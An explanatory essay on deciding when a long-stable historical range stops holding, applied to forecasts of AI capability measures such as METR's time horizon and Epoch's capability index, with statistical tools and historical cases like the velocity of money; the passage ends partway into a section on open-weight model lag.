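# When to stop using a long-stable historical range to forecast AI trends

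## What a stable range is and how it stops holding

Many AI forecasts assume that a quantity, such as a yearly growth rate, a price, or a ratio between two kinds of computing, will stay where it has been for years. A quantity's range is the band of values, or of growth rates, in which it has stayed over its recorded history. A break is a lasting change in the quantity's level or growth rate, after which the old range predicts badly. Statisticians have methods for finding breaks, but AI records are short and noisy, and the tests that produce them keep changing, so a forecaster usually has to decide whether a break has occurred before the evidence is conclusive.

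At the end of December 2025, a forecaster wants to know how long a software task AI models will be able to complete a year later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released a month earlier, had the longest horizon on record that December. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) originally put it at 289 minutes. Thirteen months after the model's release, growth at the old rate would bring the horizon to about 18 hours.

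However, in the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025 and 185 days in 2024, compared with 210 days historically. From the same starting point, a 135-day doubling time leads to about 38 hours. Kwa and colleagues had also seen signs of a speed-up, but they had low confidence in a trend fitted to 2024 and 2025 alone because it was based on only seven frontier models. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the old rate is kept.

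The forecaster Ajeya Cotra faced that choice in January 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run rate implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24, unsure whether that rate still held. Weeks later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. But METR's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, it would have been a little over six hours when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. That is within the interval, so the result cast doubt on the old rate but didn't rule it out.

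### Three things people call stable

In the simplest kind of stable range, a quantity stays between two values. If renting a certain chip has cost between $2 and $3 an hour for three years, the natural forecast for next year is $2 to $3 an hour.

A constant growth rate is different, since the quantity itself never sits still. Suppose a horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at months 7, 14, 21 and 28. The steps between those numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so on ordinary graph paper the curve bends upward ever more steeply. Now take logarithms to base 2, which count doublings: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The steps are all equal, and the points fall on a straight line. In general, if *h*(0) is the starting value and *d* the doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double), then *h*(*t*) = *h*(0) × 2^(*t*/*d*), and

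log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*(0) + *t*/*d*.

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling has the same height, so growth with a constant doubling time *d* is a straight line with a slope of 1/*d* doublings per unit of time. A seven-month doubling time means 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, which multiplies the quantity by about 3.3. A four-month doubling time means three doublings a year, which multiplies it by 8.

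The third case is a constant ratio between two growing quantities. Say a company uses 10 units of computing to train models and 20 to run them, and a year later 40 and 80. Both have quadrupled and the ratio is still 2. But if the computing for running models grows fivefold a year while training grows fourfold, the ratio rises to 2.5 after one year and 3.1 after two, and it will soon leave any fixed range. The ratio can also stay constant when both trends change. If both quantities slow from quadrupling to doubling in the same year, the ratio stays at 2 and a chart of it doesn't show the slowdown, but a forecast of either quantity from its past growth will be far too high.

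### How the two main measures work

To build the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They hired skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times (an average computed on logarithms) as each task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the team fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

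probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's horizon. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish several times faster than people.

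A straight line on this scale is easy to interpret only if each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans roughly 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Models crossing this range would rise faster on METR's chart even if the underlying pace of progress had not changed.

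The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the research group Epoch AI, which introduced it in October 2025 because single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, wear out. Once every new model scores near 100%, a benchmark cannot tell them apart. The ECI merges many benchmarks into one score per model (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the underlying formula:

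expected score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, meaning how quickly scores climb as capability passes difficulty. The fit estimates all three at once, and the models that have taken several benchmarks tie the scale together. If the same models do well on test A and badly on test B, then B is harder, and a newcomer that has taken only harder tests can still be placed against older models that took only easier ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with equal difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the shallow one and 72% on the steep one. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the absolute numbers mean nothing and only differences count. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded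 roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. ECI points thus already behave something like a logarithm, and steady progress makes a straight line on an ordinary axis.

### Trend lines, residuals and the frontier

A trend line is the line that best fits the record. The vertical gap between an observation and the line is the observation's residual, and the best fit is usually the least-squares line, which has the smallest sum of squared residuals. Epoch AI publishes dated scores for frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. A least-squares line through the scores of the thirteen frontier models from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises 14.2 points a year. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, and the line's value on its release date is 152.4, so its residual is −2.1, the largest in size of the thirteen. A typical residual is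 a little over 1 point.

Which models count as frontier depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 held METR's record in December 2025, but it scored about 150 on the ECI, behind the 153 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days before it. A series made only of records also cannot go down, so a slowdown appears only as a period without new records, which is easier to overlook than the high new point that marks a speed-up.

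The slope of a trend can generally be estimated more reliably than any single point on it. METR's original interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, a factor of more than eleven, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time since 2019 at between 166 and 240 days. They explain that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together, which has little effect on the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

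### Five ways a range fails

A hypothetical index has gained 10 points a year, from 100 in year 1 to 130 in year 4. The table shows several ways it could continue.

| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Outlier | 130 | 155 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Level shift | 130 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 |
| Change of slope | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 |
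| Slow drift | 133 | 146 | 160 | 175 | 191 |
| Change in the measure | 130 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 |

An outlier is a single observation far from the trend, after which the series returns to it, so the forecast should be left alone. After a level shift, the growth rate is unchanged but every value is 15 points higher, so the old line misses by 15 every year until someone moves it up. A change of slope starts with a smaller miss (150 in year 5, against 155 for the outlier) but leads to much larger errors, because the miss grows by 10 points a year and reaches 40 by year 8. Epoch's data may show a change of slope with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering. They have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for other models.

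In the slow-drift row, the yearly gain rises by one point a year, from 10 to 16. Each year's gain is so close to the last that a forecaster who compares the newest result only with the previous year's will see nothing odd. But by year 8, the original line is 21 points too low.

The last row has the same numbers as the level shift, but here the testers have switched to a new set of tasks that gives every model 15 points more, and AI progress has not changed. You can't distinguish the two cases by collecting more scores from new models, but you can by running an old model on the new test. If the year-4 model now scores 145, the jump came from the test. METR did something like this in January 2026, when it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon went from 138 to 214 minutes although the model was the same, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 also shortened.

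The first surprising result is rarely enough to show what caused it. The ECI line above reaches about 168 when extended to early November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a residual of 6 points, which is some five times the typical size. A residual that large is a good reason to suspect that the old slope no longer holds, but an outlier or a level shift would explain this one score just as well.

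### The two errors

A forecaster can raise a false alarm by declaring a break when none has occurred, or recognize a real break late by continuing to use the old range. The time between a break and its recognition is the detection delay. With a given stream of data, guarding against one of these errors makes the other worse.

Suppose results scatter independently around a known trend line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the rule is to declare a break as soon as one result lands far enough above the line. Suppose also that a real break raises the level by 4 points.

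| Declare a break at | Chance of a false alarm in 20 results | Average wait after a real break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points above the line | 97% | 1.2 results |
| 4 points above the line | 37% | 2 results |
| 6 points above the line | 3% | 6.3 results |

The low threshold detects the break almost at once, but it will almost certainly give a false alarm first. The high threshold rarely gives a false alarm, but Epoch's frontier models have arrived about every 53 days, so waiting for 6.3 of them takes eleven months. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, whereas cleaner data can reduce both. With half the scatter, a 3-point threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at 3% and detects the break after an average of 1.2 results.

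Ho and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of the ECI method. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which progress suddenly sped up, fitted a line with one bend, and counted a detection when the growth rate after the bend divided by the rate before it exceeded a set threshold. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. In simulations with no speed-up, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection about four times slower. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method can flag something worth investigating but cannot settle whether progress has sped up, which seems right given the false alarm rate. A fixed threshold can also narrowly exclude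 a bend, as it did on the real record, where the bend in April 2024 had a ratio of 1.95 and the threshold was 2.

Which error is worse depends on what the forecast is for. Someone preparing safety measures for much more capable models may accept several false alarms to avoid recognizing one real change late. A false alarm may be worse than late recognition for someone signing a ten-year computing contract based on the new rate.

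The order of work also matters. The forecaster first asks how much trust the record earns, since six years of data with a dozen frontier models is less evidence than it seems. The next step is to check whether the measure has changed, because a statistical test will find a break as readily when the measure changes as when the trend itself does. Only then is it worth testing the past record for a break and asking whether a sharp bend or a smooth curve describes it better. New results need a separate rule, chosen before they arrive, and a standard for how much evidence is enough to drop the range. The last step is to choose what to forecast in its place.

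## How much a long record should be trusted

Suppose a quantity has stayed within the same range for 20 years. If its chance of leaving had been 1 in 4 each year, a run that long would happen only about once in 300 cases, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. It is much less informative about small risks. A quantity with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 would stay in range for 20 years 67% of the time, and one with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would do so 98% of the time. The record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower chance over the higher one, but the risk of leaving within the next decade is 18% at 1 in 50 and 1% at 1 in 1,000.

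### Ranges fixed in advance

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn such a run into a single probability, the rule of succession. It applies to a range that someone fixed before the record began. Let *p* be the chance of staying inside in any one year, and assume that *p* never changes and that the years are independent. Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start. A run of *n* years inside has probability *p*ⁿ, so after the run the plausibility of each *p* is proportional to *p*ⁿ. Averaging the chance of *m* more years inside over all those values gives

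∫ *p*ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 20 years inside, the chance of staying one more year is 21/22, so the chance of leaving next year is 1/22, or 4.5%. The chance of staying ten more years is 21/31, which leaves 10/31, or 32%, for leaving at some point in the decade. Ten independent risks of 1/22 would add up to 37%. The rule gives less because each further year inside is more evidence that the range is durable.

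The answer depends partly on the starting assumption. Treating all values of *p* as equally plausible is like having already seen one year inside the range and one outside. Statisticians often start instead with the equivalent of half a year of each, which gives 1/42 for next year instead of 1/22. A bigger problem for forecasting is the assumption that *p* never changes. The rule estimates a risk that was there all along, but a forecaster who suspects a break usually thinks something new has happened. A year outside the range may also be only an outlier rather than a break.

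### Ranges drawn from the data

Forecasters usually choose a range after seeing the data. For example, they might take 20 past values and use the lowest and highest as the limits. All 20 values then fall inside the range by construction, so the fact that they do is not evidence that the range is reliable.

If the 20 past values and the next one are independent and nothing has changed, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21. It falls outside the old range if it is the new highest or lowest, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With *n* past values the probability is 2/(*n* + 1), about twice Laplace's figure. The next ten years' values all stay within the old range only if the highest and lowest of the 30 values are both among the first 20, which has a probability of 20/30 × 19/29, or 44%. So even if nothing has changed, at least one value is more likely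 than not to leave the range within a decade, and a value just outside it is weak evidence of a break.

These figures also assume that the observations are independent, but in many series each year's value depends heavily on the last. If neighboring values have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, 20 observations estimate the average about as precisely as two independent ones would (the formula is *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation). In a random walk, where each value equals the last one plus a random step, the 21st value falls outside the range of the first 20 a quarter of the time, the same risk as with only seven independent observations. AI records have the same weakness. The thirteen frontier models behind the ECI trend line came out within 21 months, from a few companies, and were scored on many of the same tests, so they provide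 less information than thirteen independent results would.

Dividing the record into shorter periods doesn't help either. Twenty years contain 80 quarters, so by Laplace's rule the chance of leaving the range next quarter is only 1/82. But the chance of leaving within ten years is 40/121, or 33%, almost the same as before. As the periods get shorter, this chance approaches one third, which is the ten years ahead divided by the thirty years of past and future combined.

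### Duration as a guide to duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same one third by a different argument. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore predicted, with 50% confidence, that the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

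Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, applied this reasoning to the survival of the human species. In general, something of age *t* has a probability of 1/(1 + *Y*) of lasting at least *Y* × *t* longer. Under this rule, a range that has held for 20 years has an even chance of holding for another 20, and the 95% interval for how much longer it will hold runs from six months to 780 years.

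The rule gives AI trends a high chance of ending soon because their records are short. At the end of 2025, METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months for between six and seven years, which implies a chance of about 13% that the trend would end within a year. The ECI's pace of 14 points a year dates only from September 2024, so as of December 2026 the same calculation gives about 31%.

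In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that Gott's argument doesn't support predictions of this kind. He accepts Gott's formula for something in progress whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, he argues, the chance of lasting to some later age is the share of such things that reach the later age divided by the share that reach the present one, which depends entirely on how long things of this kind tend to last. For example, Gott's rule gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, although the actual chance is zero.

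In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917. It gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Caves points out that giving every major-league club an equal chance each year would have made it 26%. Gott has reported that the 95% version of the rule was right for about 94.6% of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still open. But Caves accepts the formula for a large group caught at random points in their careers, so this test doesn't answer his objection to using it for a single case of known age. Caves would keep the rule for things with no identifiable time scale. If a forecaster knows nothing else about an AI trend, 13% or 31% is a reasonable starting point, which the forecaster can then revise using test results (the subject of "How much evidence is enough").

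### How often technological trends have jumped

If the forecast depends on how long trends like this last, it makes sense to look at other technologies. The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the ratings of chess programs.

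AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and labeled those of at least a hundred years "large". It also labeled a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

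Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused all the large, robust jumps. The most extreme was the invention of nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

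The 32% figure is too high for trends in general because AI Impacts (2019) was looking for jumps when it chose its cases. It had about ninety suggestions, many of them responses to a bounty or to questions on Facebook and Quora, and it also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It followed no formal selection procedure, so it treats its figures as something like an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, reports a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would count as large and robust, as its author supposes, the share is 8%.

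The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. That is around 400 years of progress if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years when measured against the steeper, hyperbolic curve that warships of the period had been following.

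Relying on the survey can also cause the opposite error in AI forecasts, because its threshold is so high. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the earlier trend line, which is about five months of progress. A permanent doubling of the growth rate might never produce a ten-year jump, but it would make a forecast badly wrong within a year or two. Some of the survey's trends also changed pace. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after a discovery in 1987 it rose by 5.7 a year. AI Impacts' counts are therefore a guide to how often technology leaps ahead by a decade or more, but the breaks that matter most in AI forecasting are much smaller and probably more common.

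### The velocity of money

Economists once relied on a steady growth rate, much as AI forecasters do now. The velocity of money is a country's total yearly spending on goods and services divided by its stock of money, or the number of times a year the average dollar is spent. For the narrow measure called M1, which then consisted of currency and checkable deposits, US velocity was 6.7 in early 1985 ($3,817 billion divided by $568 billion).

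Velocity had been rising since the end of the Second World War. Gordon (1984) put its growth at 3.0% a year from 1953 to 1979. When velocity grows that steadily, forecasters can predict spending from the money supply. If M1 grows by 7% and velocity by 3%, spending grows by about 10%. Dewald (1988) recounts in *Monetarism Is Dead; Long Live the Quantity Theory* that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had a forecasting equation in which spending rose by about 3% a year regardless of money growth. Wall Street and Washington both adopted it.

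In the first half of 1982, M1 grew at an annual rate of 7%. Spending should have grown at about 10%, but it grew at 2.2%. In *Rules Plus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (1985), Frank Morris, then president of the Boston Fed, compared velocity with its 1970–80 trend and reported that the typical gap during those years had been 1%. Velocity was still on trend at the end of 1981, but it was 9% below a year later and more than 16% below by mid-1985.

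The yearly figures show how hard this was to recognize at the time. For the table, we calculated growth from each first quarter to the next, using current data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Velocity of M1 Money Stock*.

| Year to the first quarter of | Growth in M1 velocity |
|---|---|
| 1960 to 1981 (22 years) | between −0.7% and 6.8%, average 3.3% |
| 1982 | −1.7% |
| 1983 | −3.0% |
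| 1984 | 3.1% |
| 1985 | 1.6% |
| 1986 | −4.4% |
| 1987 | −10.3% |

The 1982 figure was outside the old range, but with 22 earlier values there was a 9% chance of that (2/23) even if nothing had changed. The 1983 figure was much stronger evidence of a change, because if the years were independent and nothing had changed, the two newest of 24 values would be the two lowest only once in 276 cases. Growth then went back inside the range for two years, and an observer in early 1985 could reasonably have called 1982 and 1983 outliers. The two years after that showed that they were not.

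The Federal Reserve reacted fairly quickly. It set its M1 target aside in the second half of 1982, and in 1983 and 1985 it restarted the target from the current level of M1, in effect treating the change as a level shift. By 1987, Judd and Trehan note, it set no M1 target. Some forecasters kept relying on M1 for longer. Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of forecasting from the money supply, saw that M1 had grown fast until mid-1983 and then slowed, so he predicted a recession in the first half of 1984 and thought inflation might reach 9% by the end of the year. According to Morris, the economy grew at an 8.4% rate in that half-year, and inflation fell in the second half. Years later, Friedman told Nelson (2007), "I think those predictions in the '80s were bad."

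Velocity never settled back into steady growth. It was 6.3 at the end of 1993, 10.7 at the end of 2007 and 5.5 at the end of 2019. (The sheer drop to 1.6 in the spring of 2020 is mostly a change in the measure, because the Federal Reserve added savings deposits to M1.)

### Mechanism or coincidence

Economists in 1981 explained the rise in velocity by saying that households and businesses were getting better at managing their cash, so they needed less of it for each dollar they spent. Motley and Scadding's *Monetary Policy and Velocity* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1985) describes another explanation. Inflation had pushed interest rates higher with each business cycle, which made it steadily more expensive to hold money that earned no interest. Both explanations fit the years from 1950 to 1981, but they imply different outcomes when inflation falls, and it fell sharply in the early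 1980s.

A longer record would have helped to choose between them. In the fifty years before 1930, when interest rates were mostly stable or falling, velocity declined on average. Dewald's evidence also favors inflation. Dewald and William Gavin forecast spending in each US business cycle from the three cycles before it, and only changes in the inflation trend were consistently linked to their errors. So the 3% growth was real, but it depended on rising inflation and would not return once inflation fell. The later drop seems to have had another cause. Judd and Trehan found no clear upward shift in the demand for M1 until 1985 and 1986, after banks had begun to pay interest on checking accounts and people had started to keep savings in them.

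A mechanism in the full sense is something that pushes a quantity back when it strays, or a limit that it cannot cross. If the rent for a chip falls below the cost of running it, owners switch it off, and if the rent rises far above that cost, other suppliers come in. A price band held in place like that deserves more trust than its age alone would justify, for as long as those costs stay put. A coincidental range has nothing behind it except its record. Several questions help to tell the two apart:

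- What would happen if the quantity left the range? A forecaster who believes in a mechanism should be able to name what would bring it back, and roughly how fast. Nobody lost money when velocity grew by 1% instead of 3%, so nobody had a reason to correct it.
- Does the range also hold where the supposed cause is missing? If velocity had risen before 1930 too, the inflation explanation would be in trouble.
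- How many other quantities did someone look through to find this one? Suppose a ratio has an even chance each year of staying within some band. It will stay there for ten years running about once in 1,000 cases, but a search through 1,000 such ratios has a 62% chance of turning up at least one.
- Does the limit apply to new methods? Explosives stayed within a narrow range for a thousand years because they all used chemical energy, and nuclear fission does not. Similarly, Grace notes that physicists understood the standard theory of superconductivity to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a ceramic managed it at over 90.
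- What does the mechanism need in order to continue, and is that about to change? A pace of AI progress that depends on companies multiplying their spending every year can last only as long as they can find the money.

The last two questions sometimes let a forecaster see a break coming. Until 1957 the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, and the record speed rose gradually. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out at about 7,000 knots. Even a long record of plane speeds gave no sign of the resulting jump, but Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted it, because the first rocket with enough range was bound to be many times faster than any plane.

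## Checking whether the measure has changed

Before testing a series for a break, a forecaster should list every date when its measurement method changed. If a suspected break falls close to one of those dates, the new method is the first explanation to rule out. A change of method can also hide a real break. If progress slows in the same month that testers drop their hardest tasks, scores may keep rising as before.

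### METR's new task suite

METR's January 2026 revision of the time horizon is a useful case because METR published the old and new results side by side. METR dropped 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and edited 53 others, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged.

| Doubling time of the time horizon | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
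| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row didn't change, partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trends start from the same three points. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Lowering the middle of the series and raising the end left the average slope the same but made the series bend more. The pace since 2023 was 1.2 times the pace since 2019 on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, so someone testing for a break would find more evidence of one after the revision. The difference also matters for forecasts, because a 165-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 4.6 in a year and a 131-day one multiplies it by 6.9.

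METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the last two rows of the table compare slightly different groups. Comparing the same two models on both suites avoids that problem. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Opus 4.5 are 5.7 doublings apart on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one, so the implied doubling time falls from 172 days to 151.

METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, which could have caused some of the change. To find out, it ran a few models in every combination. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

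| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon with both the old and new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation between runs explain most of the changes.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If the added three-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, recent models gain from them, but GPT-4 doesn't because it fails them anyway. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most tasks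 in the new suite came from the old one, so the shift is larger than it looks from the interval.

The human completion times are another weak point, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Errors in these estimates mainly affect the newest models, so they can change the trend's slope as well as its level. If overestimates had doubled Opus 4.5's measured horizon, the true gap from GPT-4 would be 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 179 days instead of 151.

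### Saturation, refitting and more frequent releases

A benchmark saturates when models get nearly everything right. Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points every year, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15. By the ECI formula, models with capabilities of 130, 144, 158 and 172 would score 18%, 65%, 94% and 99%. Someone who looked only at the scores would think progress had been fast at first and then nearly stopped.

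The ECI corrects for this by converting scores back into capability, but the conversion is unreliable near the top. On this benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.3 points of capability, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 4.7, or four months of progress. A few questions with wrong answer keys can therefore change a strong model's capability estimate a lot. Faulty benchmarks are common enough to matter. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had graded one newly reviewed benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others had too little information to grade.

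Saturation makes time horizon estimates more uncertain on the high side. On METR's old suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Doubling the number of long tasks reduced that to 2.3 times, but METR says even the new suite has relatively few tasks the latest models can't do.

Because the ECI estimates models and benchmarks together, refitting it with new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose the raw fit puts GPT-5 2.0 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a newer model 1.5 units above GPT-5. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so each unit is worth 10 points and the newer model scores 165. If an added benchmark shrinks the gap between the two fixed models to 1.8 units, each unit becomes worth 11.1 points, and the newer model scores 166.7 even though it still leads GPT-5 by 1.5 units. Refitting alone can therefore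 make a forecast based on one version of the index miss on the next.

More frequent releases can also raise a line drawn through record scores. Suppose release scores vary around the true state of the art with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of two releases will be 1.1 points above the state of the art, and the best of eight will be 2.8 points above it. If companies went from two releases a quarter to eight, records would rise by 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year, without any improvement in the underlying technology. Each record would also add less, which could look like a slowdown. At the same annual rate, each record adds 2 points if one arrives every 53 days, but only 1.2 if one arrives every month. A least-squares line also weights every model equally, so if most records come from one busy year, the line mostly describes that year.

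### Could one artifact explain the 2024 speed-up?

The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence that AI progress sped up. Both measures moved from older kinds of test to reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models appeared, and that change could have caused both accelerations.

Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. Adding them shifts the meaning of "capability" toward what the new models do best. In the ECI's fit, these benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, so a small gain in ability raises scores more. The fit allows for different slopes but assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. If they don't, steady progress can look like a speed-up.

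METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. The shortest are single software actions, while the longer ones need many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 35% to 60% on a ten-step task. The share of METR's tasks that the best models complete began to rise faster once it passed about 25%, which is roughly the share of the suite made up of short tasks.

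The timing can't show whether the speed-up is real or an artifact of tests shifting toward reasoning, because a real speed-up from reasoning models would have begun at about the same time. The tests may also have shifted because valuable work depends on reasoning, in which case they became better measures. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, shows no speed-up in 2024, which is consistent with an artifact, but it has results for only a couple of models from before then.

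Later growth is some evidence against one version of the artifact. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and the best models crossed that stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of under 10 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the following February, had one of about an hour. If the flat stretch were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed afterward. Instead, the horizon doubled about every 113 days on the new suite and 115 days on the old one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. This doesn't rule out an effect from the steeper rise in difficulty among long tasks, since the newer models are still working through those.

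Several checks could narrow the question:

- Refit the ECI with a differently shaped curve and see whether the speed-up survives.
- Score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it came out.
- Let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came out before or after the model taking it.
- Keep only benchmarks with similar slopes, spread across the whole range of difficulty.

If changing the curve removed the speed-up, that would be strong evidence of an artifact. A speed-up that remained would be weaker evidence of a real change, because any reasonable S-shaped curve is likely to give much the same broad picture. In the checks that discard benchmarks, losing the speed-up would be less conclusive, because a smaller set gives noisier scores, which could hide a real speed-up. Until someone has run these checks, the agreement between the two measures should count for much less than two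 independent results would.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. Forecasters often treat this lag as a stable range of a few months, but the range depends on which tests they use and the day they measure it.

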